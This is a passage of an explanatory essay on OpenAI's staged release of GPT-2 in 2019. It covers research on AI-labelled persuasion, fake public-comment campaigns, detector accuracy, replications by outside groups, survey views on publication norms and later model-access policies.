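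Readers could learn from a label that a model wrote a text when the text itself doesn't show it, but the label may not make the text less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, written by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They told some participants that the author was an AI model, told others that it was a human expert, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference small enough to be due to chance, even though 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

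This is evidence that knowing a machine wrote a text isn't enough to protect readers from its influence, but the messages were not deceptive. They were arguments about unfamiliar issues, the researchers had corrected factual errors, and an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. A fake product review, by contrast, is worthless to a reader who knows that no customer wrote it. The evidence on arguments is also mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes another experiment in which people judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. Knowing that a machine wrote a text probably helps readers most against false testimony, but people who fake testimony have no reason to label it.

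Awareness helps even less when the harm comes from volume. Analysts could trace more than 21 million of the FCC's 22 million comments to search-and-replace programs by their wording. Text from a language model lacks that clue, and without it suspicion may achieve little. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times report, describes more than 20,000 comments that a Southern California air-quality regulator received before a vote on fees for gas heaters. The comments came through a platform that advertises its use of AI. Suspicious staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. The board rejected the fees by seven votes to five.

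It is unclear what the AI did in that campaign, and the comments may not have decided the vote, because the board also faced a threat of legal action from a federal prosecutor. But the staff still could not find out how many of the senders were real, even though they were already wary.

A large volume of requests can cause trouble even when every request is honest. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service caused by AI agents, which are programs able to act with some independence. If thousands of people use such programs to file longer appeals, knowing that they are real people does not shorten the queue. Limiting how often each person can apply would reduce the number of requests but do little about their complexity.

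Weiss proposed CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep programs out. Zelikman also expected checks on users' identity and activity to help, at least for a while. Website operators have to know about a threat before they take such measures, so Zhang was right that publicity matters. But a warning and some convincing samples would be enough to inform them, without releasing the weights.

### Who gains more from publication?

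Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out a way to weigh these effects in *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They considered whether a publication would do more for attackers, who want to misuse a technology, or for defenders, who try to prevent misuse. They asked whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether attackers could use it. They asked the same about defenders, as well as how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good one existed, and how hard it would be to put into general use.

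Suppose that in 2019, while OpenAI is deciding whether to publish GPT-2's full weights, a small lobbying firm wants to send a government agency 5,000 different comments on a proposed rule. The firm is the attacker and the agency is the defender.

| Question | Answer in this example | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Would the firm get the model anyway? | It cannot train one, but it can download the smallest GPT-2 | Some help to the firm |
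| Could the firm use it? | Yes, with free software and old comments from the agency's website | Some help to the firm |
| Would the agency know of the threat anyway? | Yes, from OpenAI's announcement | Little help to the agency |
| Would more people work on a solution? | Yes, researchers could use the model to build and test detectors | Some help to the agency |
| Is there a good solution? | Detectors make mistakes, but a CAPTCHA would slow the firm down | Little help, since a CAPTCHA does not require the weights |
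| Is it easy to put into use? | Yes, the agency controls its own website | No effect |

On these assumptions, the weights help the firm only slightly more than the agency, because Weiss showed that the smallest model and some sorting by hand were already enough. The larger model would mainly save labour and allow longer comments. Detectors might not offset the firm's advantage. Shevlane and Dafoe cite researchers who built a fake-news generator called Grover and found that its articles were harder to detect after they removed the ones their own detector caught.

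The result depends on the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to matter most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. The lobbying firm is in that zone. A government with its own AI researchers is above it and would gain little from the weights, as Anandkumar had argued in February. Shevlane and Dafoe answered this kind of argument by saying that one should consider all likely wrongdoers, not only the most capable.

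They also thought researchers should ignore the chance that another lab would soon publish the same work, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This supports the position of Zelikman, who valued the GPT-2 decision largely as a precedent.

Their main reason for caution was that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to fix than software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. Zhang had treated artificial speech as harmless once people know it exists, but people have good reason to rely on a familiar voice, and a company could not easily tell its staff to stop doing so. Shevlane and Dafoe had similar doubts about simply warning society about fake text, because constant suspicion is a burden and can lead people to distrust true information.

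They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases. But they considered only security, and they acknowledged that the general benefits of sharing research might outweigh the harm. Two of Zhang's reasons for releasing GPT-2, faster research and results that others could check, were unrelated to security, so he could have accepted much of their analysis and still wanted the weights published.

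## What happened by November 2019 and how the decision was judged

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, almost nine months after announcing it. Hugh Zhang had asked OpenAI to commit to a release date, but it never did. The closest it came was in August, when it said it planned to release the largest model "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or misuse of a smaller version changed its plans.

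| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Also published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | the technical paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | samples from all four models, part of the WebText dataset and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | the first version of OpenAI's report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | about 1.5 billion | a stronger detector and the final report |

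These are the corrected counts. On the model's code page, OpenAI put the earlier ones down to an error, without saying what it was.

### What OpenAI learned about the risks

Between releases, OpenAI let four university groups study the larger models. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their early experiments, they picked the best outputs by hand, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In one group, 72% of readers judged these stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

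Hand-picking hides how well a model usually writes, so Kreps and McCain then ran a test without a human editor. Each of the three larger models wrote 300 continuations of the first sentence of a Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and similar clutter. For each model, 200 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, read one story each. They rated the story from 1 to 4 on how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers converted the total into a score from 1 to 10.

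The 355-million model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. If the conversion subtracted 2 from the total, 6.91 means an average of just under 3 out of 4 on each question. OpenAI wrote that the small gain over the 774-million model made it more inclined to release the full one. That gain was small enough to be due to chance, but comparing only those two models left out most of the improvement, which had come with the 774-million model. OpenAI had published that model in August, and said in the post announcing the release that the Cornell results made it "generally more cautious".

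The experiment covered a single news story, and its readers rated only machine-written text, so the scores have no human benchmark. Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away, but one objected that a story from the 355-million-parameter model described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that the author might not be human.

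OpenAI also trained an existing language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's text from human-written web pages. It was right about 95% of the time on the full model's text, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI thought this too low for a detector to work alone, and an example shows why. Suppose a website receives 10,000 comments, 100 of them machine-written, and the detector is right about 95% of each kind:

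Machine-written comments flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95

Human comments flagged by mistake: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

About five in six of the flagged comments would come from people. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, the false alarms in this example would fall to about ten.

The detector did worse on short texts and reached 90% accuracy only at about 70 words, which is longer than many online comments. Its accuracy also depended on the method used to pick each word from GPT-2's probabilities. A detector trained on text made with one method could do no better than guessing on text made with another, though training on more varied text reduced the problem. OpenAI published the detector to help researchers and acknowledged that it would also help people trying to evade it.

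Three terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white-supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. They had each version complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The output soon took on the vocabulary and themes of the source material, although the white-supremacist text drifted at one point into an attack on Christianity. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to catch. The researchers showed that GPT-2 could imitate propaganda, but not that the imitations would persuade anyone.

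OpenAI's staff looked for misuse by watching public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported that forum users had discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding, and that the discussion had declined by the May release. They attributed the discussion to the press coverage in February, so OpenAI's publicity had apparently reached some of the people it was worried about. By November they had seen discussion of spam and phishing but no code for either, and OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

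This evidence is more reliable for misuse by amateurs than by professionals. OpenAI could not see what governments or skilled criminals did in private, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. A small campaign could also escape notice. Reading extremist forums, for example, would not have revealed Weiss's machine-written comments. Still, OpenAI found nothing like the flood of fake posts that Zelikman had predicted for Reddit, although a rough equivalent of the full model had been public since August.

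### How long the delay lasted

Critics had predicted in February that someone could copy GPT-2 within a month or two. They were roughly right about how hard it was to copy, but copies took longer to reach the public. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, but none had yet published a copy of the largest version.

A team from the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI built Grover at about the speed the critics expected, starting in April and announcing its models in late May. Grover was similar to GPT-2 but was trained on news articles, so a user could give it a headline and a web address and get a matching story. According to Shevlane, readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people.

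The team held back the largest Grover at first but published the training code and emailed the model to researchers who asked. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he vetted these researchers by searching for their names on Google. He thought "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers needed such models to build defences. In September, with other large models already public, his team released the largest Grover.

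In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 of computing power, which Google gave him for free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he complained that the documentation for Google's chips was a "sprawling mess", which forced him to solve many problems by trial and error.

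Leahy's model was as large as GPT-2 but much worse. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, he admitted "several rookie mistakes" in testing it, such as mixing test material with training material. Its corrected perplexity on LAMBADA was 109.47, about three times that of even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Leahy thought he knew what had gone wrong and thought it would be easy to fix. Zellers agreed that Leahy had got nearly everything right, and thought another month and more data would have made the model far better.

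Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Clark described the possible misuse to him in more detail, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then persuaded him not to. The researcher did not expect the model to do much direct harm, but he argued that laboratories would one day build far more powerful systems and would need time to make them safe, and that GPT-2 was an early chance to make such caution normal. Leahy kept his model private because he did not want to be the "famous case" of someone who broke the norm. He also thought that someone could save money by using his model as the starting point for a better one.

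On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its scores generally fell between those of OpenAI's two largest models. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote that the two students had no earlier experience of language modelling. The students had adapted Grover's code and built their own version of WebText from Reddit links. The group argued that many others could do the same, and that large models were the best tools for countering machine-written text.

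The reported costs of this project vary because they cover different things. Training one model took about $50,000 of computing at cloud prices, which matched Howard's February estimate before he allowed for mistakes. The students trained ten models, using about $500,000 of computing donated by Google, and found that the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could have trained a model for under $10,000.

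In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters. Users could choose its writing style, such as that of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be useful for malicious purposes, and CTRL largely removed that difficulty. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, but not OpenAI's policy team. Salesforce asked users not to promote violence or hate, but admitted that the request was not legally binding.

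All four projects used Google's cloud computers. Gokaslan thought Google wanted researchers to publish work that showed off its chips, because for a time it was much easier to train such models on Google's chips than on Nvidia's. The Google team that supplied the Brown students asked them to release their model quietly. OpenAI was therefore trying to slow the spread of large models while Google, a much richer company, had a commercial reason to help people train them.

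Other organisations followed OpenAI's schedule, including some that doubted its reasons. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, announced in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought people overrated the risk of fake news, but held back out of respect for colleagues who had "thought hard about these issues". Researchers at Facebook and Harvard did not publish a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained. Nvidia released the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model but not the weights. Cameron, Shevlane's source at OpenAI, said Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity, but this is an outsider's account.

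Shevlane judged the staged release "a partial success". He estimated that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. He thought companies cooperated more easily than universities because company managers can block a publication, and company lawyers and publicity staff worry about risk. But the delay required everyone able to train such a model to hold back, and two students were able to end it.

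He also thought OpenAI had weakened its own policy by giving so few researchers access. Its template agreement required partners to report every four weeks and to submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Zellers's team built Grover after OpenAI offered it only restricted use of a model smaller than the largest, and the Brown students had also originally wanted to study GPT-2. OpenAI could have used their help, since Cameron recalled that in April a colleague had "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out how little research they had to base their decisions on.

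By November 2019, there was little left to gain by withholding GPT-2. In its post that month, OpenAI said it was finishing the staged release to give the field a complete test case, even though larger models were already available. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

### How researchers judged it

Most of the recorded judgments date from August, when OpenAI published the first version of its report. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) includes several. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release "a useful experiment". Cohen, of the Brown project, thought that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

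Others valued the example more than the delay. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, did not think a staged release was particularly useful for work that people could replicate so easily, but she expected people to see it as an option for future projects. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark also defended the decision as a precedent, saying that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

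The Next Web reported the full release in November 2019 under the headline "Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release ...". None of the main published accounts of the episode describes how r/MachineLearning reacted to the full release.

A survey from that autumn gives a better idea of opinion in the field than individual quotations do. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, Baobao Zhang (not the Hugh Zhang who wrote for The Gradient), Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers who had papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least some of the questions. They reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

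They asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", meaning a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing a piece of work. Of those who answered, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed. 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

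Few of these researchers, then, held the strictest view of openness, on which OpenAI had a duty to publish the weights. The rest did not necessarily approve of withholding them, since a person can support a review without agreeing with its outcome, and respondents on average wanted researchers to encourage one another to share models. The survey had no question on whether OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 was right, and only 17% of those contacted took part. By 2020 one of the two conferences, NeurIPS, was requiring authors to describe the wider impact of their work, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

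### Later models

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2. Instead of repeating the staged release, it began in June to offer access through an online service. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation, but never held the weights, so OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the model. Shevlane thought the service brought in outside researchers more easily than the GPT-2 partnerships had. GPT-3 was also at least ten times as expensive to train as GPT-2, so students were less likely to reproduce it. For people who wanted the weights, the service was more restrictive than the staged release, which had ended in their publication.

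In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history over open models. He was discussing its general policy, and GPT-2's weights had been public for more than five years, so his remark is better read as a judgement on what OpenAI did after releasing them.

In April 2026 Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. This was closer to the original sense of responsible disclosure than OpenAI's policy had been, since the recipients could repair the flaws they found. The danger was also easier to test, because an attack on a program either works or fails, whereas OpenAI had to guess how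 people would use convincing prose. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, without publishing its weights and with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.
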